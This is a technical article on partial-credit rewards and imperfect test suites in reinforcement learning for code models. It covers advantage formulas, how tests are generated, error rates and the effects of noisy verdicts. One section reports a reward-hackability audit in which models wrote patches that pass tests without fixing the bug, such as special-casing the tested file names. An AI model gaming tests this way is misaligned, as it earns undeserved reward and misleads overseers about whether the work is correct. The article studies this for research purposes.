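# Partial-credit rewards for code models trained on imperfect test suites

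## How code models learn from test results

A code model is a language model that writes programs. Developers improve such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming problem several times, a computer runs each attempt against a set of tests, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The usual all-or-nothing rule rewards only programs that pass every test, while a partial-credit rule also gives some reward to programs that pass some of the tests. The choice matters because test suites contain mistakes. If a test is wrong, a correct program fails it, and the all-or-nothing rule gives that program the same reward as one that does not run at all.

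The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such rewards, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Earlier practice was to train a second model to imitate human judgments and use its scores as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with an automatic check, called the verifier, such as a comparison with an answer key or a run of unit tests. The verifier costs little and needs no human annotators, and researchers have widely assumed that it is hard to game.

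### One training step

A training step begins with a problem, typically from a programming contest. The problem includes a statement, limits on input size, and a time limit. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several programs for it, with enough randomness that they differ. Each program is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. A sandbox runs every program on every test input and compares the output with the expected output. A reward rule turns each program's results into a single number, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights in proportion to how each program scored relative to the rest of its group.

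Even academic training runs can involve a large number of tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 64 problems and 16 rollouts per problem in each of 768 steps, or about 786,000 programs in total. One of its two sources of problems, LeetCodeDataset, has an average of 100 tests per suite according to *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), so a single step can take roughly 100,000 test runs. Nobody checks the verdicts at that rate, so errors in a suite directly affect the model's updates.

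The binary reward is 1 for a program that passes every test (a full pass) and 0 otherwise. The pass rate is the fraction of the suite's tests that a program passes, and trainers can also use it directly as a reward. A program that passes nine tests out of ten has a pass rate of 0.9 and a binary reward of 0. The binary reward is sparse, meaning that nearly every rollout on a hard problem gets 0. The pass rate is dense, since it usually separates one failed program from another. How finely it separates them depends on the number of tests. Wang and colleagues count an average of 96 tests per problem in the CodeContests dataset, but the median in TACO, another large training set, is 10, so for at least half of TACO's problems the pass rate moves in steps of a tenth or more.

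A false positive is a wrong program that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct program that it rejects. Both definitions depend on a standard of correctness outside the test suite, such as the verdict of the contest site where the problem first appeared.

To judge whether training has worked, researchers mostly report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. The standard estimate draws n programs, counts the c that pass, and computes

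pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take eight programs of which three pass. Pass@1 is 3/8, or 0.375, and pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or about 0.93. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 3/8)⁴, gives 0.85, and Li and colleagues avoid it because it systematically underestimates the true value. A high pass@1 means that the model is reliable. A high pass@16 means only that a solution lies somewhere within its reach, so a change in training can raise one figure and lower the other.

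### From rewards to advantages

A raw reward is not very informative by itself. A reward of 1 provides no new information on a problem that the model always solves, but a lot on a problem that it almost never solves. Training therefore uses the advantage, which measures how far a rollout's reward is above or below the expected reward for that problem. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

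An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with that network and uses the group's own average:

GRPO advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token of a program gets that program's advantage. A sound first half and a fatal last line thus move up or down together.

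The other common method is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models and credit to earlier work by Wouter Kool and colleagues. It compares each rollout with the others only:

RLOO advantage = reward − mean reward of the other rollouts in the group.

Leaving a rollout's own reward out of the baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, but in practice this hardly differs from subtracting the full group mean. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for a group of G rollouts, the two results differ by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, which the learning rate absorbs. The main difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

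Some variants skip dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes one of them, Dr. GRPO, arguing that the division gives too much weight to problems where almost all rollouts succeed or almost all fail. The standard deviation is small for those problems, so dividing by it inflates the advantages.

Under binary reward, the earlier group of eight with three full passes has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(3 × 5)/8, or about 0.484. A passing program gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The table compares these values with those under the other two rules, and with those for groups with one full pass and with none.

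| Rule | 3 of 8 pass (passing / failing) | 1 of 8 passes (passing / failing) | 0 of 8 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.29 / −0.77 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.63 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 | 0 |
| RLOO | +0.71 / −0.43 | +1.00 / −0.14 | 0 |

The middle column shows why the division is disputed. Under GRPO, a lone success gets an advantage of +2.65, more than double the +1.29 for each success in a group with three. Under Dr. GRPO, the lone success's advantage is only 40% larger. The harder problem, with one success, still moves the model less than the easier one, with three. Bay and Yearick show that under binary reward the strength of a group's whole update is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. The update from the group with one success is therefore 68% as strong as the update from the group with three under GRPO, and 47% as strong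 under Dr. GRPO. Both methods give evenly split groups the strongest updates, but the division narrows the gap between those groups and the rest. It also amplifies undeserved rewards, since a wrong program gets the same +2.65 if it is the only one in its group to pass the tests.

### Groups that teach nothing

In the table's last column, every reward equals the mean of 0, so GRPO's formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual implementation and sets the advantage to zero in that case, and Li and colleagues get the same result by adding a small constant to the denominator. Eight full passes have the same effect as eight failures. The model learns nothing from such a zero-advantage group, although sampling and testing it takes as much compute as any other group.

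How often this happens follows from the model's chance of success. If each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the rest, then all G rollouts agree with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

With groups of eight samples (G = 8), less than 1% of groups yield no gradient when the success rate p is 0.5, but 66% yield none when p is 0.05. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write fast code for AMD's graphics chips, works through a similar case with 6% success and groups of eight, where over 60% of groups yield no gradient.

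Measured rates are of the same order. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on contest problems with ten rollouts each, and found that typically 60% to 70% of groups had zero advantage under binary reward. The model had up to four attempts at each problem, with test feedback between attempts. The count includes groups in which every rollout succeeded, so it measures wasted sampling rather than how many problems were too hard. Bay and Yearick calculated a rate of 44% for groups of eight from recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. The rate may well be higher for code than for mathematics, but this comparison is inconclusive because the two figures come from different models and group sizes.

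Trainers can reduce this waste in several ways. One variant, DAPO, samples extra problems and discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. Trainers can also choose the problems beforehand. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B try each of 11,636 problems ten times. They kept the roughly 3,300 problems with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.9. Larger groups also help, but they require more computation. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 rollouts to deliver 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, and a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69.

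None of these remedies helps when a problem's test suite contains a test that every correct program fails. No honest solution can pass the full suite, however good the model is and however large the group, so the problem looks impossible under a binary reward. Filtering by difficulty then removes the problem without revealing the faulty test.

The pass rate does produce a signal in such a group, which is the basic appeal of partial credit. Suppose a suite has ten tests and eight programs pass 9, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1 of them. Binary reward gives all eight programs zero. If the reward is the pass rate, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.245, so GRPO assigns the first program an advantage of about +2.04 and the last two about −1.22 each. But the first program could be correct and have failed a bad test, or it could be a shortcut that no small fix would make correct.

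### Where the tests come from

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that contest sites such as Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode publish their problems but keep their tests private. Anyone training on those problems has to make new tests. Early dataset builders either altered known inputs at random, which often broke the problem's rules, or had a language model write inputs directly, which ruled out large ones such as a graph with a million vertices. Current pipelines have the model write programs that produce the tests.

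*CodeContests+*, for example, uses two language-model agents to create tests. The first reads the problem, thinks of mistakes that contestants might make, and writes a generator, a program that prints inputs of a requested size and kind. It also writes about 20 commands for running the generator, from small cases to very large ones. Running each command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and repeated runs with new random seeds bring that to about 100. The second agent writes a validator, which checks each input against the constraints in the problem statement. If the task is to put the vertices of a directed graph in order, for instance, the graph must contain no cycle, because otherwise no valid order exists. When the validator finds a violation, the first agent revises its generator. Finally, a known correct solution runs on each valid input, and its output becomes the expected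 answer.

As a test, the validator must accept the sample inputs printed in the problem statement. This catches a validator that is too strict, but not one that has overlooked a constraint. *CodeContests+* reports having no automatic remedy for overlooked constraints, so a small number of invalid inputs get through.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, put more effort into difficult inputs and into the expected answers. One of their examples asks for the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path edge by edge is quick on random trees, which are shallow, but very slow on a tree that is one long chain, so random tests would not catch the problem. Their pipeline has a language model describe several flawed programs, work out where each would fail or run out of time, and write an input generator for each case. For the expected answers,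 they run up to eight human-written solutions and require two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Some problems accept several answers, so comparing outputs as text is not always enough. In their dataset, 25.4% of the problems need a special judging function, which a language model also writes. The process costs about 23 cents per problem in model fees.

Other recent pipelines vary the same parts. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) applies the agreement rule to each input separately, keeping it only if a large share of the reference solutions give consistent outputs, and ends with about 60 tests per problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) shows the model one verified human solution while it writes the generator. Zhang and colleagues start from programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests, and ask for new inputs that make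 at least one of these programs fail. They then validate the inputs, run the reference code, group similar tests and keep a varied selection, which leaves about 200 tests per problem. They still expect flaws from gaps in the validators and from reference solutions that are not robust enough, so they changed the reward as well as the tests.

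## Errors in test suites and the rule that every test must pass

A test has an input, an expected output and a checker that compares the program's output with the expected one. Any of the three can be wrong. The suite can also omit important inputs, and the software that runs it can fail. Some of these faults cause wrong programs to pass (false positives), and others cause correct programs to fail (false negatives). The two kinds of error affect the binary reward very differently, because a wrong program must pass every test to earn it, while a correct program loses it by failing a single faulty test.

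### Where the errors come from

The main source of false positives is tests that cover too few cases. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, includes one that asks for the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT program that builds a sorted list but turns it into a set in the last line, which discards the order. The program passes all of HumanEval's tests for the task but fails when both lists are 6, 8, 1.

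A large suite can still miss programs that are too slow. One AtCoder problem gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and asks for the longest walk to the right that never steps up. He and colleagues found a model-written program that starts a new walk from every square. On random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the program finishes in time. But on steadily falling heights, every walk runs to the last square, for a total of about five billion steps. This kind of error matters more for models than for people, because timeouts account for 30.0% of the incorrect programs from the three models that He and colleagues sampled, against 14.9% of the incorrect human ones.

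Inputs that break a problem's rules mostly cause false negatives. If a vertex-ordering task gets a graph with a cycle, the expected output is whatever the reference program happened to print, and another correct program may print something else or crash. *CodeContests+* (Wang and colleagues) ran its validators over the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) had made those tests by altering existing inputs, and had kept an altered input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output on it. This filter evidently let invalid inputs through, since correct programs can give the same output on an input that the problem forbids.

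Validators also err in both directions. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) have a language model attack each validator with illegal inputs, which it should reject, and with unusual legal ones, such as an input of the smallest allowed size, which it should accept. A validator that is too loose lets invalid tests into the suite, while one that is too strict leads to false positives by rejecting edge cases that would have caught wrong programs.

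A test's expected output can be wrong if the reference program that computed it has a bug. HumanEval's reference solution for validating dates is missing a pair of brackets in a condition that mixes "and" with "or", so it rejects the 31st of every month. None of the benchmark's own tests exposed this, so the bug was harmless there. But if someone had added a date such as 31 December 1999 and taken the expected answer from the reference, correct programs would have failed the new test and programs with the same bug would have passed. Liu and colleagues found defective reference solutions for 18 tasks, or 11% of the benchmark. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow.

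Checkers mostly fail by being too strict. He et al. describe a problem that asks for the quotient of two whole numbers to within 0.001. A model's program prints ten decimal places and passes the official tests, but the suite in the TACO training set compares outputs as text and rejects it. A problem with many valid answers needs a checker that tests whether an answer meets the problem's conditions. A checker that tests only some of the conditions accepts wrong answers. Writing a complete one can be a hard programming problem in itself, as when it must decide whether two graphs have the same structure, an example from Shi et al. They needed human experts to write or repair the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases.

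Time limits can cause both false positives and false negatives. Slow programs can pass when the limit is generous and the inputs are small, and correct programs can fail when the limit is tight, especially in slow languages. Li, Choi and colleagues point out that some hard contest problems can be solved within the time limit only in a language such as C++. If a Python program with the right algorithm fails on such a problem, whether that is a false negative depends on the standard of correctness, since the contest site might also have rejected it.

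Even a correct test suite gives wrong results if the software that runs it malfunctions. In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), control runs with known-good code changes went wrong because the software had not installed the official test files before applying the change. After this was fixed, the known-good change passed and an empty change failed on all five tasks checked. A fault of this kind affects every program in the same way, whereas with flaky execution the same program can pass once and fail the next time because the machine is overloaded or a test depends on random numbers.

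### How often suites are wrong

Researchers usually treat a suite as a classifier and run it on programs whose correctness they know from elsewhere. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, uses two figures. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of correct programs that pass, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect programs that fail. A third figure, precision, is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Precision also depends on who wrote the programs. If a fraction π of them are correct, then

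precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR)).

Suppose a test suite passes 95% of correct programs and fails 95% of wrong ones. Its precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, is 95% if half of all programs are correct, but only 50% if one in twenty is. On a hard problem, where few programs are correct, half of the rewards can therefore go to wrong programs.

The "false positive rate" reported for CodeContests is easy to misread because it is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or one minus precision. Li, Choi and colleagues, who built the dataset, report a rate of 62% with an average of 12.4 tests per problem, and 4% after they raised the average to 203.7 and dropped poorly tested problems. They examined by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems, so 4% is two programs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. If programs too slow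 for the contest count as wrong, the rate fell only from 88% to 46%. The lower rates, 4% and 46%, are for the validation problems. Training problems have less than half as many tests, and the researchers did not filter them for coverage.

Liu and colleagues' tool, EvalPlus, increased HumanEval's average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models they tried. GPT-4's dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, and the largest relative falls were 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. The researchers then picked about 16 tests per task, choosing those that covered the most code, caught planted bugs or caught other models' mistakes. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller set, only 1.8 percentage points higher than on the full one.

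These score drops do not show how many of the newly rejected programs were wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, in which researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests but failed extended ones. Only about half of these programs were wrong.

He et al. measured both kinds of error. They sampled ten programs from each of three models for each of 1,253 contest problems, and took ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. They used official tests or Codeforces verdicts to determine whether each program was correct. The table gives precision and recall in percent, averaged over difficulty levels. The last three rows show results for their HardTests suites as they added more demanding kinds of input.

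| Test suite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (precision / recall) | GPT-4o (precision / recall) | Human programs (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 / 79.0 | 87.8 / 75.4 | 81.5 / 80.8 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 / 86.0 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 77.9 / 86.3 |
| HardTests, small inputs only | 42.4 / 92.3 | 80.9 / 97.7 | 62.7 / 94.2 |
| HardTests, plus larger generated inputs | 64.7 / 92.0 | 91.2 / 96.9 | 76.8 / 93.2 |
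| HardTests, plus inputs aimed at flawed programs | 79.2 / 91.7 | 93.2 / 96.5 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

TACO's suites reject between a fifth and a quarter of correct programs. They also accept many wrong ones, especially when the model is weak and the problem is hard. On the hardest problems, only 17.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's accepted programs are correct, against 55.9% with the full HardTests suites. In the last three rows, precision rises by 12 to 37 points while recall falls by about one. The paper's text puts the loss of recall within 1%, but its detailed results include larger losses, such as a fall from 98.6% to 93.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model on the hardest problems. The gain in precision still outweighs the loss of recall.

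*Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, describes another pipeline for making tests and reports that its suites detect 93% to 95% of wrong programs. The researchers obtained these programs by prompting models of different sizes to write like programmers of different skill, so the errors of a model in training may be harder to catch. The paper does not report what share of correct programs the suites reject. It does report that about 4,000 problems in a verified version of TACO have five tests or fewer.

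The best-documented errors are in repository tasks. In these, a model writes a patch, or code change, to resolve a real bug report in an existing codebase, and the project's tests check the patch. SWE-bench is the standard benchmark for such tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a human-screened subset of 500. *RoboBugBench* (2026) reports that the 93 annotators who did the screening flagged 61.1% of 1,699 tasks for tests that could reject a valid patch. It also cites a later study in which the tests for 77% of the tasks that passed the screening accepted at least one incorrect patch.

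*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily a model can find such patches. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and asked it to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran every candidate and compared the behaviour of those that passed with that of the reference patch. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. One patch sets the required security options only for the exact file names in the test. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, a wrong patch passed the tests on between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

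The figures depend heavily on the attacker and on the definition of "wrong". A patch that behaves differently from the reference may be a legitimate alternative. If only differences on inputs from the bug report count, the two rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. A model in training also would not see the reference patch, and without that excerpt Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. The first version of the audit gave 28.6% for the weaker attacker, and Gupta and Joshi still quote a figure close to that in their survey. Rajan lowered the rate after finding that the attacker had written the reference fix on three of the 14 tasks counted as vulnerable.

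Models that are trying to solve the task produce fewer wrong passes. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the data behind an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% differed from the reference on a case in the bug report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. No person labelled any of the patches, and a second model reviewer's verdicts would have given a higher share of wrong fixes.

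Many tasks in the same benchmark reject correct solutions. From the benchmark's 500 tasks, OpenAI selected 138 on which models performed inconsistently and, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Rajan cites OpenAI's finding that at least 59.4% of the 138 reject correct solutions. The selection favoured broken tasks, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every other task is sound.

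Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) calls a task valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. An automated audit of its 731 original tasks flagged 387 for revision by engineers. After the repairs, Rajan sampled 100 tasks and found that 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch. *Veritas* (2026) audited another benchmark and confirmed by running code that 27 of 82 tasks accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

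### Why adding tests trades one error for the other

Suppose that each of a suite's m tests is bad with probability q, independently of the others. A correct program passes the suite only if none of them is bad, which happens with probability

(1 − q)ᵐ.

For small q this is close to e^(−qm), which depends only on qm, the expected number of bad tests in the suite. With a 1% error rate and 200 tests, a suite has two bad tests on average, and only 13% of correct programs pass.

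By the same calculation, a wrong program that fails each test with probability d passes all m tests with probability (1 − d)ᵐ, so adding tests makes the suite more likely to reject it. The table uses q = 1% and, to represent a fairly subtle bug, d = 5%.

| Number of tests | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 11 points |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 31 points |
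| 40 | 67% | 13% | 54 points |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 36 points |
| 200 | 13% | under 0.01% | 13 points |

Three tests hardly distinguish the two programs. Forty tests do so much better, and 200 stop nearly every wrong program along with most of the correct ones. Setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives the suite size that separates them best:

m = ln[ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − q)] / [ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − d)].

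The best size here is about 40 tests. If only one test in a thousand is bad, the best size is about 78 tests and the difference rises from 54 to 91 points. Beyond a few dozen tests, lowering the error rate of each test helps far more than adding tests. The formula weighs both kinds of error equally, so a trainer more worried about false positives would choose a larger suite.

Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches from the audit, and checked each test against the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed the reference. The causes were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documented behaviour. At that rate, if a single unchecked test were added, a correct patch would have a 38% chance of passing. The sample covers only 11 tasks. Running each new test on the reference patch easily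 removes this kind of defect.

That check cannot catch a test that the reference passes but a different correct solution fails. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports this problem in SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The project's developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. This is unsurprising, since they had written the tests with the reference in view. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

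With a careful pipeline, adding tests can do more good than harm. *AutoCode* (2025) uses a validator to reduce false negatives by blocking malformed inputs, and a generator with varied strategies to reduce false positives. Wang and colleagues ran their suites on 1.72 million contest submissions with known verdicts. As they increased the average number of tests per problem from 25 to 98, the number of problems with true-positive and true-negative rates both at 90% or higher kept growing. With validated inputs, q was evidently low enough for extra tests to keep helping. Even their smallest suites yielded over 80% more such problems than the original CodeContests, with a quarter of the tests.

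### Errors that recur and errors that cluster

The formula (1 − q)ᵐ assumes that bad tests occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, which is not true of real suites. If 10% of tests were bad in this way, the formula gives 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, as the share of correct programs that would pass a suite of 40. In CodeContests, about a third of the generated inputs are invalid and each training problem has about 96 tests. If every invalid input failed correct programs, the share passing would be 0.671⁹⁶, or roughly 2 in 10¹⁷. Even if only one invalid input in ten did so, about 4% would pass, whereas He and colleagues measured 86% for human programs.

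One reason is that many invalid inputs do no damage, because correct programs happen to agree on them. The other is that bad tests cluster by problem. A missing checker or a misread constraint can make most of one problem's tests wrong without affecting other problems. Wang and colleagues compared verdicts on up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each of 10,166 CodeContests problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the suite accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. They attribute this to invalid inputs and the lack of custom checkers, and consider those problems practically impossible to solve.

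This result is hard to reconcile with the 86% from He and colleagues. If the tests for 4,000 of the 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of correct programs, the average acceptance rate across problems cannot exceed about 65%, even if the tests for all the others are perfect. The two teams used different samples, since all the human programs in the HardTests comparison were written for Codeforces problems, while CodeContests draws on several sites. The teams may also have compared outputs differently. The clusters certainly exist, but the figure of 4,000 may depend on the judging set-up as well as on the tests.

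When bad tests are clustered in some problems, correct programs pass at least as often as they would if the same average rate of bad tests were spread evenly. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because (1 − q)ᵐ is convex in q. At the 10% rate, an even spread lets correct programs pass only 1.5% of the time. If all the bad tests belong to a tenth of the problems, correct programs pass on the other 90% of problems but never on that tenth.

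Whether errors recur matters as much as whether they cluster. A flaky machine causes random errors, which occur independently in each run with a probability that depends only on whether the program is correct. A bad test causes a persistent error, which recurs every time the same program runs. Suppose that correct programs pass the suite 67% of the time, as with 40 tests and q = 1%, and that all eight rollouts in a group are correct. If the errors are random, the probability that at least one rollout is rewarded is 99.99%. If they come from bad tests that every correct program fails, all eight rollouts pass in 67% of groups and none passes in the other 33%.

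Many persistent errors reject only some correct programs. In the quotient problem, for example, a program passes if it prints the same number of decimals as the reference but fails if it prints ten. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement for checkers of mathematical answers in which wrong rejections within a group of eight rollouts had a correlation of 0.53, though the shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of that.

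The calculation for wrong programs needs a similar correction. The chance d of failing a test varies with the bug and the kind of input, so by the same convexity argument, the average wrong program passes the whole suite more often than a single average d suggests. For the AtCoder program that walks from every square, d is practically zero on random heights, so it would pass a thousand random tests as easily as ten, but it would fail a single test with steadily falling heights.

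## What wrong verdicts do to a model in training

Random errors, such as those from a flaky machine, mostly slow learning down. Recurring errors from a bad test can stop it, even at the same error rate. If the model learns to trigger a false positive, it can end up worse than it was before training.

### Random errors shrink the gap between right and wrong

Suppose that a verifier rejects a correct program with probability a (the false negative rate) and accepts a wrong one with probability b (the false positive rate), whatever else is true of the program. Under binary reward, a correct program then earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b. The gap between them is

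J = 1 − a − b,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below zero the verifier accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones. In the earlier example of a suite with 40 tests, 1% of them bad, a correct program passed 67% of the time and a subtly wrong one 13% of the time, so J for those two programs is 0.54.

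Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves this gap unchanged, and GRPO then divides it by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. A correct program's expected advantage therefore exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to work out how w, the probability that the model writes a wrong program for a given problem, changes during training:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

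where η is the learning rate. Since η, σ and the squares are all positive, the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, w falls towards zero and the model ends up writing only correct programs. At exactly zero, training has no systematic effect. Below zero, wrong programs become more likely until they crowd out everything else. As long as J is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning. At J = 0.5, for instance, training needs roughly twice as many steps, and a trainer who knows the error rates can correct the gradient for them.

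This prediction holds only if the model writes a correct program at least occasionally, because training cannot reinforce something that never occurs. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, a term that many trainers add to keep the model close to its starting point. With that penalty, w settles at an intermediate value that depends on J, so noise also lowers the final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty. They ran each program on its tests and flipped the verdict at random, with separate rates for correct and wrong programs. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps with groups of eight. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

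| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J correctly predicts whether the model improves or gets worse. Whether noisy runs eventually catch up is still open, because training stopped after two passes over the data, when those runs were still two to six points behind. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the equation suggests. The model lost nearly all its ability, while the runs at J = 0.3, which is three times as large in magnitude, gained a few points. Rad and colleagues suspect that a worsening model writes longer answers, some of which hit the length limit and earn zero even when the reasoning was sound. These false negatives would lower J further.

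J cannot explain the 1.4-point difference between the two runs at J = 0.3, but σ can. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, we can average GRPO's formula over all possible groups of eight. A correct program's expected advantage then exceeds a wrong one's by 2.26 with clean rewards, by 0.75 if the verifier rejects 70% of correct programs, and by 0.60 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones. False positives shrink the gap more here because the model writes far more wrong programs than correct ones. On a problem that the model solves more than half the time, false negatives shrink it more. Rad and colleagues connect the difference between the runs to their result that accuracy approaches 100% faster when there are no false negatives. But by that result, the run with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse. The theory and the experiment agree if false positives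 do more damage early in training, when most programs are wrong, and false negatives do more damage late.

Experiments in mathematics also show that models can learn from very noisy rewards, with some exceptions. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30% flips, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only a delay. Mansouri and colleagues, using a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

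### Flipped tests under a pass-rate reward

With partial credit, a random error in one test no longer decides the whole reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B with the pass rate as the reward. They used 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, so a program could earn 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An answer without a code block earned −0.25, and they never flipped that penalty.

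Errors were injected in four ways, each with a probability of 10%. The table gives the average pass rate on 90 validation problems at the end of training, measured with the true tests and including the penalty.

| What the researchers flipped | Final validation reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 4 |
| All results of the whole group together | 0.883 | 6 |
| One test's result for every rollout in the group | 0.881 | 2 |
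| All results of a single rollout | 0.863 | 2 |
| Each test result on its own | 0.852 | 2 |

Errors that the whole group shares barely hurt performance, while errors that hit individual programs lower it by two to three points. Most rows are based on few runs, but the pattern makes sense. Flipping a whole group turns each pass rate r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one, or 80% of it at f = 10%, so it still points in the right direction. Flipping programs separately can rank a worse program above a better one in the same group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then distorts the comparison further.

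Most of the study's other runs flip whole groups, which is the mildest of the four kinds at a given rate. Averaged over two late evaluations, the loss was 0.6 points at a 20% flip rate, 2.0 at 30% and 8.4 at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as evidence that training tolerates a flip rate of up to 15%, but Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general threshold.

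The results are even less informative about the binary reward. If each of three test results flips with a probability of 10%, a correct program is recorded as passing all three only 73% of the time, and every further test lowers that share. Under a pass-rate reward, the expected gap between two programs' scores is 80% of the true gap regardless of the number of tests, and with more tests the flips also average out within each score. This is an advantage of partial credit, but only against random errors.

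The noise was also redrawn each time the model trained on a problem. With 48 problems per step and 260 steps, the model trained on each problem about 33 times. At a 10% flip rate, the chance that a problem's rewards were inverted on most of those occasions is about two in a billion. A bad test, by contrast, gives the same wrong result every time. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent errors.

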